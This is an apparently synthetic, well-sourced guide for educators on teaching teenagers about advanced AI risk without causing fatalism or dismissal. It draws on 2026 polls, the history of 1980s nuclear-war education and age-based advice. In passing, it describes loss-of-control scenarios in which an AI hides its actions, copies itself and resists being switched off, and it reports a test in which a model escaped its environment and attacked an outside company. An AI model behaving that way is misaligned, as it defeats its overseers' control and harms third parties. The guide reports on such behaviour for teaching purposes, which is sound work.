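# Teaching young people about advanced AI risk without causing fatalism or dismissal

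## What young people already hear and believe about advanced AI risk

Advanced AI risk is the possibility that AI systems more capable than today's will cause very large harm, either because people misuse them or lose control of them. The worst case is human extinction. Some people who build the most capable systems put the chance of extinction above one in ten, while other researchers with long careers in the field know of no realistic way for it to happen. For years, mostly specialists argued about this. Then, in September 2026, one researcher's resignation post drew more than a hundred million views within days. Anyone who now raises AI with a class of fifteen-year-olds should assume that some of them have heard AI might kill them and that others have heard this is hype.

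### The kinds of risk

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), an explainer for general readers, describes two broad paths to catastrophe. In misuse, a person or group uses a very capable system to do damage they could not do alone, such as designing a biological weapon or crippling a country's infrastructure with a cyberattack. In loss of control, the system pursues something its developers did not intend and they cannot stop it. It might hide what it is doing, copy itself to other machines and resist attempts to switch it off. Researchers also worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI faster than people can check the results.

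Either path could lead to human extinction, the collapse of civilisation, or a permanent loss of human control over society. People who talk about "doom" often leave it unclear which of these they mean. An extinction estimate, which AI researchers call p(doom), is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

Axios cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that present AI systems, which include the ones students use for homework, cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, concealing its actions and gaining access to real-world systems. Axios adds that some AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) have already behaved in ways that resemble what researchers fear.

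Deepfakes (faked images, audio or video of real people), machine-written essays and automated jobs are different from advanced AI risk. Existing systems cause these harms, the victims can come forward, and courts, schools and governments can respond afterwards. Advanced AI risk concerns systems that nobody has built yet, and in the worst cases it would be too late to respond. The two categories overlap somewhat, since criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, which also feature in the catastrophic scenarios, and much of the worry about jobs is about the future. A student who says "AI scares me" could mean either kind of harm, so a teacher who guesses may address the wrong fear.

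### Fatalism, dismissal and considered scepticism

A student who responds to AI risk with fatalism or dismissal has stopped thinking about it. Fatalism is the belief that the bad outcome is coming and nothing anyone does will change it. A fatalistic student might say, "Why bother picking a degree? We'll all be dead by 2030." Dismissal is deciding the risk isn't worth thinking about without having weighed the arguments. A dismissive student might say, "That's just Terminator stuff, can we move on?"

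Reasoned doubt is different from dismissal. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, called cyberattacks and disinformation serious risks in September 2026 but said he knew of no realistic scenario for actually killing all humans, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Marcus has considered the scenarios and found them unrealistic, and a student who reaches the same conclusion after working through the arguments has met the lesson's aim.

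It can be hard to tell the two apart by wording alone. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that week that it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop". The phrase describes worried people's state of mind and doesn't address their argument. But Michael also gave a brief reason for his view, arguing that the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government could reduce the harms. A student's wording also reveals little, so the way to find out is to ask about the reasons behind it.

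### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and explained why on X. Coxon had spent about three years in AI research at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI. In the post, which The Next Web quotes, Coxon accused the companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity this decade.

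Replies from Coxon's former colleagues, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, made the resignation much harder to ignore. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the effort to make an AI system's aims match what people intend, wrote that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, another senior researcher there, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Hubinger's figure is one person's judgement, and expert estimates vary very widely, but it came from a named person in a relevant job, and the decade it covers will end while today's teenagers are in their twenties.

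According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people saw Hubinger's post, which came weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, as a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing. The Next Web reports that Coxon responded to the marketing accusation by saying they had left two months before receiving any equity, so they had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Students have probably heard the accusation but not Coxon's response.

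Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared the reach of Coxon's post with that of earlier warnings. Jan Leike said much the same thing in his post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", reached about 1 million. Coxon's post passed 100 million within days, and The Next Web later put it at 150 million. X counts a view each time a post is displayed, so fewer people read it than these figures suggest, and none of the counts separates out teenagers.

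Lichtenberg attributes Coxon's large audience to timing, since Americans had turned against data centres earlier in the year, and to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. In a cascade, people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, whatever the evidence. This can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one. A class can use the example to discuss why "everyone is talking about it" is no reason to believe Coxon over Leike, whose similar warning drew a fraction of the audience.

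Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon's post didn't say what people are supposed to do about the threat. Within days, Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development, and Representative Lori Trahan pointed to a bipartisan bill for oversight of advanced models. The post's omission still matters for teaching, because a young person who saw only the post saw a threat without any response to it.

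Parents were reacting too. KEYT's *Parents confront a new fear* (2026), a CNN story that the Californian station carried, opens with Molly Kinder, a former think-tank researcher who studies AI's effect on jobs. She came across the warnings on her phone while walking home from dropping her children at school, and stopped. "I immediately reacted to it as a mother," she told CNN. How many parents felt the same is unknown, but the story suggests that some children will have picked up alarm at home, from parents who know the field, before any teacher mentions the subject.

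### What young people told pollsters

AI anxiety is worry or fear about AI. Pollsters and clinical researchers measure different forms of it, from unease about jobs to fear of extinction, so it matters what each pollster asked. All the polls below closed before Coxon's post.

In early 2026, Gallup asked Americans aged 14 to 29 how AI made them feel. Forty-two percent said anxious, about the same as a year before, according to The 74's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence*. Anger rose nine points to 31%. Excitement fell 14 points to 22%, and hope fell nine points to 18%.

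The 42% figure measures anxiety about generative AI, which the sponsors' report (Walton Family Foundation, 2026) defines as technology that creates new content, such as writing or images, from a user's instructions. Respondents said they were concerned about their own thinking skills and careers, so the figure should not be read as fear of catastrophe. Zach Hrynowski of Gallup suspects that feelings about AI worsened most among students near the end of school or college who see AI disrupting the work they trained for. His theory is consistent with *AI anxiety core*, a newsletter report on the same data from The Up and Up. It says that respondents aged 14 to 21 were less anxious than older ones, so the 42% may not apply to a school class.

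The Pew Research Center has tracked young adults' views of AI the longest. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 55% of adults under 30 feel more concern than excitement about AI's growing role in everyday life. The figure was 31% in 2021 and 39% in 2024. Among older adults, most of the rise came in the first two years of that period, so young adults have been catching up. The share of under-30s who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years is 73%, up from 61% in 2024.

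Younger teenagers were more optimistic, at least in autumn 2025. In *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) asked 13- to 17-year-olds what effect AI would have over 20 years. For themselves, 36% expected a positive effect and 15% a negative one. For society, the figures were 31% and 26%. This survey is the most useful one here because Pew also had teenagers explain their view of society's prospects in their own words. Of those who expected a negative effect, 34% wrote about overreliance or the loss of critical thinking and creativity, and a quarter wrote about jobs. Only about one in ten of them called AI a threat or ripe for misuse, or roughly 3% of all teenagers surveyed. One girl combined misuse and loss of control in her fear that "the wrong person could make AI turn against humans".

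An older poll gives a very different impression. In 2024, YouGov and the Center for Youth and AI, a youth-led advocacy group, asked American teenagers about specific risks. TIME reported that 47% were concerned that advanced AI might escape human control, compared with 58% who were concerned about deepfakes and 59% about misinformation. The poll is dated, and an advocacy group commissioned it. But together with the responses to Pew's open question, it suggests that a teacher could easily find that many teenagers say they are worried about loss of control if someone names it, but very few bring it up themselves.

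| Survey | Respondents (all US) | Dates | Subject of the main questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, via The 74 | 1,572 aged 14–29 | 24 February–4 March 2026 | Feelings about AI; effects on learning and work |
| McClain and Park | 3,488 adults, with results for ages 18–29 | 22–28 June 2026 | More use of AI in daily life; number of jobs over 20 years |
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 aged 13–17 | 25 September–9 October 2025 | Effect on oneself and on society over 20 years, with reasons |
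| YouGov, via TIME | 1,017 aged 13–18 | Late July–early August 2024 | Concern about named risks, including escape from human control |

Only YouGov explicitly asked respondents about loss of control, and none of these results measures belief in extinction. The surveys, which cover only the United States, are good evidence that young Americans are uneasy about AI, but they give little indication of whether young people are fatalistic about advanced AI risk or dismissive of it.

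### What they say without a pollster

When teenagers discuss AI among themselves, they seem to focus on things other than extinction. Zhu (2026), in *AI Is Turning Too Human*, used language models to help sort 11,083 posts about AI from r/teenagers, a large Reddit forum, into eight themes. The posts date from January 2023 to July 2026. Everyday and social use was the largest theme at 36.8%, followed by creativity at 14.1% and schoolwork at 12.0%. None of the eight themes is extinction. The most distinctive words in the theme labelled "personal control and safety" include "deepfake", "face" and "nudes". The theme about the future centres on jobs, machines replacing people and the water that data centres use. The theme closest to science fiction is about treating AI as a person, and includes a poster who asked, after an odd reply from ChatGPT, "Are they gaining consciousness?"

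Zhu built the eight themes from a sample of 600 posts written from 2023 to 2025, then used them to classify the whole collection. A worry that took off in 2026 could therefore not have become its own theme, and any posts about extinction would have been put under another label. There is also no way to check that the posters are teenagers. Perhaps more telling, they rarely discussed AI at all. Posts that matched the search terms made up 0.43% of the forum's submissions from 2023 to 2025 and 1.08% in the first seven months of 2026.

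*How my students think about AI*, a post by a teacher, dvd, on the forum LessWrong, gives the richest account of the reasoning behind these attitudes. It describes discussions in spring and summer 2026 with undergraduates at an American public university who had done readings and heard lectures on AI risk. Many raised their hands to agree that they would personally starve to death because of economic changes brought by AI. Yet most of them regarded "rogue" AI as science fiction, and some suspected that companies promote the idea to distract from job losses and the damage data centres do. The instructor sums up the students' argument as "They wouldn't build it if they think it's going to kill everyone."

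The same student can be nearly fatalistic about AI's effect on work and dismissive of the risk that AI causes extinction, so a teacher who has prepared for only one of these reactions will not be ready for that student.

Not all of it was dismissal, either. The students argued that AI does nothing until somebody types a prompt, so it has no desires of its own and no reason to resist being switched off. They also discussed the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI with orders to make paperclips uses human bodies as raw material. Any system clever enough to do that, they said, would be clever enough to know nobody had asked for it. These are real arguments, and some of them have weak points that a class can find. When dvd described a case in which an OpenAI model, during a hacking test, got out of its closed environment and attacked an outside company that it expected to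 hold the answers, the students saw a model that someone had told to hack and that had then hacked. Nobody, however, had told it to attack that company. (The instructor concedes that the explanation in class may not have been a good one.)

The students also had no sense that AI had improved quickly. Chatbots had handled their homework since they were about sixteen and still did. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the same gap in the wider public, where most people find AI only modestly useful while many of those who build it or use it obsessively fear that it could destroy humanity. If a student thinks of AI as an essay helper that makes things up, talk of extinction will seem silly, however alarmed the teacher sounds.

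This is one instructor's summary of older students' views, and the students knew that the instructor takes AI risk seriously. In a comment under the post, another instructor who had taught the subject at a state university reported a milder reaction, saying that many students there were sceptical but that the arguments for existential risk convinced some of them.

### Where the comparison with climate change breaks down

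Few people have tested lessons on advanced AI risk, so teachers who want evidence have to look to other subjects, and climate education is the obvious one. In both cases, adults have created a global danger that young people will live with longest and that no individual can remove. But three differences limit how much of the evidence from climate education applies to AI.

Climate scientists agree almost unanimously that human activity is warming the planet, though they disagree about how fast, how badly and what to do. A teacher can present the warming as settled, and many climate lessons rely on telling students how strong the agreement is. A lesson on advanced AI risk cannot rely on consensus, because even whether there is a serious danger of extinction is disputed. Estimates of its likelihood range from near certainty to far less likely than nuclear war.

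Climate change and AI risk also differ in how much harm people have observed. Students can look at a century of temperature records, and some have lived through the floods or fires that a lesson describes. No AI system has caused a catastrophe of the kind at issue, so the evidence consists of arguments about future systems and a few incidents whose meaning people dispute, such as the escape from the hacking test. This difference probably affects feelings as well as beliefs. Distress about the climate can come from experience, whereas fear of extinction by AI comes almost entirely from what other people have said, which may make that fear easier both to calm and to inflame.

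Climate change and loss of control of AI differ most in what is known about the remedy. People know that stopping global warming means no longer adding greenhouse gases to the atmosphere, and the obstacles are political, economic and practical. For loss of control, the head of alignment science at a leading company says publicly that there is no plan yet for superintelligence. Researchers are working on safeguards and ways to shut systems down, and some politicians want a pause, but there is no method that experts agree would work. Misuse is more like climate change. Axios mentions a report by the research organisation RAND that lists nine strategies for keeping AI from helping people make biological weapons, and students can examine such measures one at a time. A climate lesson that builds hope by teaching solutions could therefore transfer fairly well to misuse. A teacher who used the same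 approach unchanged for loss of control would be promising a solution that experts do not claim to have.

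## Whether to raise the subject, at what age and in which lessons

Schools can discuss advanced AI risk only when a student asks, teach only current AI harms such as deepfakes and false information, or teach advanced AI risk as a topic. No trial seems to have compared these approaches. The closest precedent is the teaching about nuclear war that spread through American schools in the 1980s. On balance, it supports teaching the topic to teenagers and discussing it with younger children only if they ask. But the research from that period is thin, and some of the lessons were bad enough that their critics were partly right.

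### Wait for questions, stop at present harms, or teach it

The best reason to wait for questions is that a lesson could cause the fear it is meant to calm. Before September 2026, few teenagers mentioned loss of control over AI unless a pollster named it, so a teacher who raises the subject will introduce some of them to it. Children also easily pick up fear from adults. A lesson on loss of control, unlike one on climate change, can't end with a known remedy.

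Students notice when schools don't mention a subject, and they draw conclusions from the silence. *Panel Hears Children Tell of Nuclear War Fears* (Mirga, 1983) describes how a committee of the US House of Representatives invited three children to testify about nuclear war in September 1983. One of them, Ursell Austin, a 16-year-old from Oakland, had first heard about nuclear bombs at home, from a television programme on Hiroshima. No school had ever mentioned the subject. Austin guessed that it "just wasn't a big deal" to the teachers, or that they were afraid. The University of Sheffield's *New Study Reveals the Depth of Children's Nuclear Anxiety* reports a similar argument from researchers that adults avoid the subject to protect children, who then have to interpret frightening images by themselves.

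Waiting for students to raise the subject also helps only those who ask. When John Goldenring and Ronald Doctor surveyed 913 Californian students in 1983, 51% had never talked to their parents about nuclear war, although most were worried about it. The figure comes from *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War* (Beardslee, 1986), a research review by a psychiatrist who had run one of the first of these studies. It concerns parents, but the same students probably wouldn't have been much more willing to approach a teacher.

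The case for teaching only present harms is stronger. Students can check the evidence for these harms, and they can do something about a deepfake this week. This approach also avoids reinforcing the suspicion, shared by some of dvd's undergraduates, that companies talk about extinction to distract people from jobs and data centres. A school with two hours a year for AI could reasonably spend both on present harms.

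This policy leaves out the claim that students have heard most loudly. They may conclude, as Austin did, that their teachers think the claim is unimportant or are afraid of it. A unit on deepfakes also won't help them see why some developers are frightened, because those developers are worried about systems that can do far more than today's. Present harms are a poor introduction to loss of control, though they work well for misuse, where a student can go from existing cyberattacks to more serious ones in a few steps.

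The case for teaching the topic is mostly civic. Today's students will vote on how to govern AI, and they hear about it in fragments from the news. Beardslee made this argument about nuclear weapons. He added that partial accounts are frightening and may put young people off, so education should be systematic and leave room for questions over time. One objection is that this asks a lot of teachers. Most have no training in the subject, the facts change monthly, and a worried or politically committed teacher can easily pass on the worry or the politics, as some nuclear educators did.

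### How American schools taught nuclear war

By spring 1982, some teachers were already improvising lessons on nuclear war. *Mounting Concern Over Nuclear War Begins To Involve Nation's Schools* (DeAbreu, 1982) described a Chicago class working out where to put the morgue if a bomb hit the city. At a private school in Massachusetts, two dozen seniors held hands, looked into each other's eyes and imagined that the other person would die in a nuclear war.

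Educators for Social Responsibility, a teachers' organisation, began in Massachusetts in 1982. It had 100 chapters and more than 10,000 members within about three years, and it produced several long teaching guides. In 1983 the National Education Association, the largest American teachers' union, published *Choices*, a ten-lesson unit for junior high schools that the Union of Concerned Scientists had written.

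Commentary's *The Scandal of Peace Education* is a hostile account of these materials, but it quotes them at length. *Choices* opens with a picture of a mushroom cloud. Students then hear accounts of the Hiroshima bombing, including a child's description of the devastation, and small groups list three or four things they felt. In a later exercise, they draw circles on a map of their city to show what a one-megaton bomb would do at each distance. The manual advises teachers to admit their own fears so that students will admit theirs. In the last two lessons, the class imagines a better world and considers actions such as writing to the president.

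Commentary's political complaints were that the units treated conflict with the Soviet Union largely as a misunderstanding and left out Soviet repression. The magazine also found a factual error. A budgeting game in *Choices* gave defence nine of the twenty tokens that stood for national spending, or 45%, but by Commentary's figures defence's share of the federal budget was between 26% and 29%.

Other complaints were about fear. Joseph Adelson and Chester E. Finn Jr. published the best-known attack, "Terrorizing Children", in the same magazine in 1985. According to The Appendix's *Honey, You're Scaring the Kids*, a history of the controversy, they argued that activist psychiatrists had greatly exaggerated how many children were afraid, and that those who brought children to testify before Congress had made them "hostages to ideology". *Indoctrinating Children with Fear and Pacifism*, on the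 website of the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly, quotes letters from children of 10 to 12 whose teachers had made them read *Warday*, a novel about nuclear war. One child hoped there would be no nuclear war because "I haven't gotten past 14 yet", and another hoped to be lucky and die in it.

A campaigner chose those letters, and nobody knows how many other children read the book without distress. Still, it's hard to think of a good reason to assign it to ten-year-olds. Tony Wagner, the head of Educators for Social Responsibility, would probably have agreed. He told the Los Angeles Times, in *Controversy Over Nuclear Age Education* (1985), that grammar schools should not teach about nuclear weapons, though their teachers should be ready to answer questions. Yet one of the organisation's guides, as Commentary quotes it, suggested asking seven- and eight-year-olds, "Do you think a war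 could end the world? Does that scare you?"

A teacher of advanced AI risk could easily make the same mistakes. Showing a film clip of killer robots would be like showing the mushroom cloud, and asking a class to picture their families in the last week before human extinction would be like the hand-holding exercise. Neither would help students judge whether the danger is real.

### What the surveys of nuclear fear found

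Adelson and Finn claimed that few children were really afraid and that adults were causing the fear. The surveys provide fairly good evidence about how many children were afraid, but only partial evidence about whether adults were the cause.

In the early 1960s the psychologist Sibylle Escalona asked children what the world would be like in ten years, without mentioning war, and most of them brought up nuclear weapons or a destructive war. Little research followed until Beardslee and John Mack, another Harvard psychiatrist, questioned 1,143 students in three American cities between 1978 and 1980. Most were concerned about some aspect of nuclear war, and some were afraid. But the sample wasn't systematic, and every question was about nuclear matters, so students knew what the adults were interested in. Beardslee later called the results "preliminary and hypothesis generating". Mack was also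 openly campaigning against American nuclear policy and wrote the introduction to *Choices*, which hurt the findings' reputation.

Surveys with better samples also found a lot of worry. Each spring, Jerald Bachman's team at the University of Michigan surveyed more than 16,000 seniors from about 130 high schools. The share of boys who said they often worried about the chance of nuclear war rose from 7.2% in 1976 to 31.2% in 1982. Over the same years, the share who agreed that nuclear or biological annihilation would probably be "the fate of all mankind within my lifetime" rose from 23% to 35% among boys and from 20% to 36% among girls. That belief is close to fatalism, though most seniors in 1982 also agreed that the human race had come through tough times before and would do so again.

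Published lessons can't have caused most of the rise, because Educators for Social Responsibility was founded in the same spring as Bachman's 1982 survey and *Choices* came out a year later. Television and newspapers are more likely causes, since students usually said they had learned about the subject from them.

How much children appeared to worry depended heavily on how the researchers asked. When Goldenring and Doctor included nuclear war in a list of 20 possible worries, 58% of their Californian students were worried or very worried about it, which put it third, behind a parent's death and bad grades. Daniel Offer's team asked 356 high-school juniors around Chicago a general question about the world's problems, and only about a fifth mentioned nuclear war or nuclear energy. In the polls on AI, too, more people report worry when the question names AI than bring it up unprompted.

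Adelson and Finn relied on the child psychiatrist Robert Coles, who interviewed children over several sessions and concluded that nuclear fear was largely confined to well-off families in the peace movement. Coles had a point about the weaker samples, but Beardslee notes that he never explained how many children took part or how they were chosen. Bachman's data also contradict his conclusion about class. Seniors who weren't planning to go to college were more pessimistic than those who were, and 46% of black seniors expected annihilation in their lifetimes, compared with 34% of white seniors.

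There was almost no evidence on whether any of this harmed children, and both sides were arguing from anecdotes. No study had shown that the nuclear threat caused serious psychiatric illness, but no one had done a large study to find out.

Several surveys found that worried teenagers were coping fairly well. The most worried teenagers in California scored higher on self-esteem and adjustment, talked to their parents more and were more hopeful that people could prevent a war. In Toronto, students who felt anxious or afraid almost every day were more likely to think they could influence politics, and those who reported no fear expressed the most helplessness. A careful Finnish survey of 6,851 young people found more anxiety among those who were confident they could help prevent war.

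But *The psychosocial impact and developmental implications of the threat of nuclear war* (Rudoy, Reznikoff and Geisinger, 1987) found that, among 270 adolescents in the American Midwest, those who felt most threatened were also more pessimistic about the world's future and their own. All these findings are correlations, so thinking about frightening things may not build confidence; confident teenagers may just be more able to think about them. The safest inference for AI lessons is that worry and fatalism are different, and that a calm class may include students who have given up.

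Eric Chivian's team surveyed 293 children at two Soviet summer camps in 1983. They had learned about nuclear war earlier than American children and knew more about it, yet 75% felt positive about the chances of preventing it, compared with 25% of the Americans. This suggests that early knowledge need not destroy hope. But one camp was for outstanding children, nearly all of them had attended official peace activities, and Soviet children had good reason to give visiting researchers the approved answer.

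Nuclear war is in some ways a closer match for advanced AI risk than climate change is. Beardslee described nuclear war as abstract, outside young people's experience and the subject of intense conflict among experts, and AI risk is all three. The big difference is that nuclear weapons already existed and had killed people in two cities. Experts in 1983 argued about policy and about how bad a war would be, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether there is a serious danger of extinction. A nuclear lesson could take the threat as given and move on to feelings and action, but an AI lesson that did so would skip the main question of whether the danger is serious.

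### The night of *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, to an audience of about 100 million. Psychologists warned that it could terrify small children and leave older ones numb and cynical. The National Education Association issued its first ever advisory to parents.

The Appendix quotes Thomas Boll, who checked with health facilities for referrals connected with the film and found no effect. He called the warnings exaggerated. Dorothy Singer of Yale, who had issued some of them, replied that they had worked, because many parents had kept their children away or watched with them. Nobody can settle that argument without a comparison group. Referrals are also a crude measure, since a child can lose a week's sleep without seeing a doctor. Chavez, Hamilton and Keilin (1986), in *The Day After*, cited findings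 by J. Schofield and M. Pavelchak that the film did affect people emotionally.

A survey by the psychologist Richard Zweigenhaft is more useful to teachers. He questioned high-school students and college freshmen in 1982 and again in 1984, a year after the film. The 1984 students were more likely to know certain facts about the weapons, but they knew no more about the political context, and by some measures less. Zweigenhaft thought this made them vulnerable to emotional appeals, including President Reagan's promise of a shield against missiles. The two surveys covered different students, and much besides the film had happened between them, but the same pattern could plausibly occur with AI. Students might be able to describe five ways a rogue system could kill everyone but not explain why some researchers doubt all five or what governments are considering, which is more important for them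 to learn.

### What frightens children at different ages

Extinction may be a less frightening topic for young children than for adolescents. Joanne Cantor, who has studied children's fright reactions to mass media since 1980, reports in *Children's Fright Responses to Television and Films* that films and television cause intense fears much more often than most people realise, and that the causes change with age. Roughly speaking, preschool children fear things that look frightening, whether or not they are real. From about eight, children worry more about realistic dangers to themselves and their families. Abstract threats, such as a political crisis or the end of civilisation, start to trouble them mainly in adolescence.

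*The Day After* was a good test of this because its most disturbing element was an idea. Cantor, Wilson and Hoffner surveyed parents after the broadcast for *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film*. The parents reported that children under 12 were much less disturbed than teenagers, and that they themselves were the most disturbed, though parents don't always know what their children feel. Parents who had stopped a child from watching were more likely to have been upset by the film themselves. The survey also found that advice from schools influenced parents' decisions more than advice from religious or political organisations, so a letter home before a lesson on AI risk is probably worth sending.

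If this carries over to AI risk, a six-year-old will understand little of the phrase "loss of control" but may lie awake over a picture of a robot with red eyes, or over a parent who is visibly scared. A fourteen-year-old can understand what human extinction would mean. The argument can therefore start to distress students at the same age they become able to follow it, and no choice of year group avoids this.

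In *Beyond Ecophobia* (1996), the American educator David Sobel proposed a rule that is now well known among environmental educators, "no tragedies before fourth grade" (about age nine or ten). Sobel worried that children who hear about vanishing rainforests before they have come to love the woods near home will distance themselves from nature altogether. In support, Sobel pointed to interviews in which committed environmentalists credited time outdoors in childhood and an adult who cared about nature. These interviews rely on adults' memories and leave out people who had the same childhood but didn't become environmentalists. Researchers don't seem to have tested the rule by teaching some children about environmental disasters early and others late, then following both groups.

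Half of Sobel's rule, that children should love nature before they have to defend it, has no counterpart in AI, because young children don't need to grow attached to chatbots. The other half, that adults shouldn't give small children problems far beyond their power, still seems to apply.

The main argument against any age limit is that children find out regardless. Mack told the House committee that 40% of the students in his survey with Beardslee had known about nuclear developments before they were 12. PBS News' *Why the tween years are a good time to talk* (2026) reports that close to two-thirds of American children aged 9 to 12 now use AI at least once a month, and that 47% say a parent has never talked to them about using it safely. This early exposure is a reason for adults to be ready with answers, but a much weaker reason to put the subject on the timetable.

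There is almost no direct evidence on young children. Beardslee found only anecdotes about those under 11, and no developmental data. A later review, *Children's and Adolescents' Response to the Prospect of Nuclear War*, also noted how little research covered young children. For AI, there is only advice. Bernard and McNall (2026), in *Let's have open and intelligent conversations with our children about AI*, argue that a ten-year-old lacks the context to tell a dispute within the AI industry from the end of the world, and that saying "don't worry about it" teaches the child to take the worry elsewhere. They suggest first asking what the child has heard and which part is bothering them. This sounds sensible, but they offer no data, and McNall founded a company that sells character education programmes to schools.

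Bernard and McNall's model answer tells the child that some of the smartest people are worried and are slowing down for that reason. Earlier in the article, however, they describe experts urging the industry to slow down, which isn't the same thing. A child who later discovers the difference has a reason to distrust the next answer. An equally simple answer that is true would be, "Some of the people who build AI are worried, others aren't, and a lot of grown-ups are working on making it safe."

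### What AI literacy lessons leave out

Many schools will teach about AI whether or not they cover advanced AI risk, and they will take their content from international frameworks. The European Commission and the OECD published a draft AI literacy framework for schools in May 2025. Its four parts are engaging with, creating with, managing and designing AI. The four parts of UNESCO's 2024 framework for students are a human-centred mindset, the ethics of AI, AI techniques and applications, and AI system design. The OECD's PISA tests, which compare 15-year-olds across countries, will assess media and AI literacy in 2029, with an emphasis on judging the credibility of content and using digital tools well.

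None of these headings mentions advanced AI risk, and a teacher could cover them all using examples from existing tools, without discussing a system that people can't switch off. UNESCO's human-centred strand comes closest because it deals with human agency and accountability, and a lesson on who should be able to stop an AI system would fit there. The frameworks leave room for the topic but give teachers little help with its hardest parts, which are reasoning about systems that don't exist yet and making sense of experts who strongly disagree. Schools that teach to the PISA assessment will have little incentive to fill the gap.

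Studies of students' views of AI in school have a similar gap. Heilala, Sikström and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Competence of K-12 Students Shapes Their AI Risk Perception*, asked 163 students at one Finnish upper secondary school to tick the concerns they associated with using AI for schoolwork. The 14 options included inaccuracy, bias, reduced creativity, addiction and the use of natural resources. None was about extinction or loss of control, even though the researchers' literature review mentions an inability to control malicious AI.

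The students also rated their own competence with AI. Those who rated themselves lower ticked more concerns in nearly every category, especially about their own learning and about misusing AI by accident. Those who rated themselves higher tended to link bias, inaccuracy and the risk that teachers would treat AI use as cheating. These results don't show that AI literacy makes students less afraid. The competence questions covered using AI tools, for example to look up information, not understanding how they work. The average score was 16.8 out of 20, so even many students in the "low" group thought they were fairly good at it. The associations were small, the school was in the middle of an AI development project, and a single survey can't show whether the confidence or the lack of concern came first. The study also doesn't establish whether skilled users worry more or less about advanced AI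 risk. Some of the people who know the technology best are among the most alarmed, so teachers shouldn't count on AI skills to reassure students.

### A decision guide

The age bands below are approximate, and a teacher's knowledge of the class should take priority over them. No row in the table is based on a trial of AI lessons.

| Age | What to do | Where it fits | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 8 | Don't raise it. If a child asks, find out what they have heard and answer in a sentence or two. Avoid frightening pictures of robots. | No planned lesson | Judgement, with some support from Cantor's research on fear |
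| 8–10 | Answer questions truthfully as they come. Teach that AI makes mistakes and that people are responsible for what it does. | Computing | Judgement; Sobel's rule points the same way but is untested |
| 11–13 | Teach present harms. Say plainly that some experts also fear much worse from future systems and that others disagree. Leave out detailed disaster scenarios. | Computing, citizenship | Judgement; Wagner thought students wanted the facts about nuclear weapons from about 12 |
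| 14–16 | Teach advanced AI risk as a topic over more than one lesson, covering misuse, loss of control and the sceptics' reasons. | Computing together with citizenship or ethics | Judgement, drawing on surveys of teenagers' nuclear fears |
| 16–19 | Have students read the arguments themselves and examine estimates and policies. | Philosophy, politics, computer science, history | Judgement; dvd's discussions show that slightly older students can argue about it seriously |

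For the two oldest groups, the choice of school subject affects what students learn about AI risk. A computing teacher can explain why a system might pursue something its developers didn't intend, but a course that stops there may leave students like Zweigenhaft's, who knew about the weapons but not the politics. Citizenship lessons can cover what governments and companies might do, subject to any legal duties of impartiality the school has. A history class can compare what people feared in 1983 with what happened, as long as the teacher adds that surviving one danger is weak evidence about another. Biology lessons can cover misuse through the ways laboratories and DNA suppliers guard against dangerous orders, without giving any detail of how to make a weapon.

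In English lessons, science fiction works better after students have met the real arguments, because many of them already think the whole idea comes from *The Terminator*. Wellbeing lessons are a poor place to introduce the topic, since they start from feelings before students have anything to reason about, and some whole-class wellbeing programmes have left students slightly worse off. A school assembly is probably worse still, because hundreds of students hear the frightening part together and hardly any of them can ask a question.

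## Which questions to teach as open and which as settled

A lesson on advanced AI risk includes different kinds of claims. An AI model's attack on an outside company during a test is a documented fact. Researchers disagree about whether AI is likely to wipe out humanity. How much danger a society should accept depends partly on what people value. A teacher who treats all these claims the same way will mislead the class about some of them.

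An open question is one on which a teacher should present more than one view without steering students to an answer. Philosophers of education call this non-directive teaching. In directive teaching, the teacher wants students to accept a particular answer, such as that the Earth is round. Philosophers disagree about how to tell which approach a question calls for.

### Three tests for an open question

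Under the behavioural criterion, a question is open if people disagree about it. This is easy to apply but counts far too many questions as open. David Aldridge's study guide *Reading Task* points out that some people deny the Earth is round, yet no school teaches its shape as an open question. Petrovic (2016), in *On the Nature of Controversy as Pedagogy*, makes the same point with Holocaust denial and asks how many people would have to disagree before a question counted as open.

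Michael Hand, a British philosopher of education, defends the epistemic criterion, under which a question is open only if opposing views on it are both reasonable. Hand thinks schools often treat questions as open without checking whether they meet this criterion. Tes' *Some topics are not open to debate* reports one of his examples, an Oxfam booklet on teaching controversial issues whose first topic was bullying. The booklet implied that teachers shouldn't take a side on bullying.

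The political criterion treats a moral question as open when the public values of a liberal democracy, such as basic rights and liberties, don't settle it. Hand objects that this confuses what a state may enforce with what a school may encourage. For example, schools can reasonably teach that eating vegetables is a good idea, even though governments shouldn't force people to eat them.

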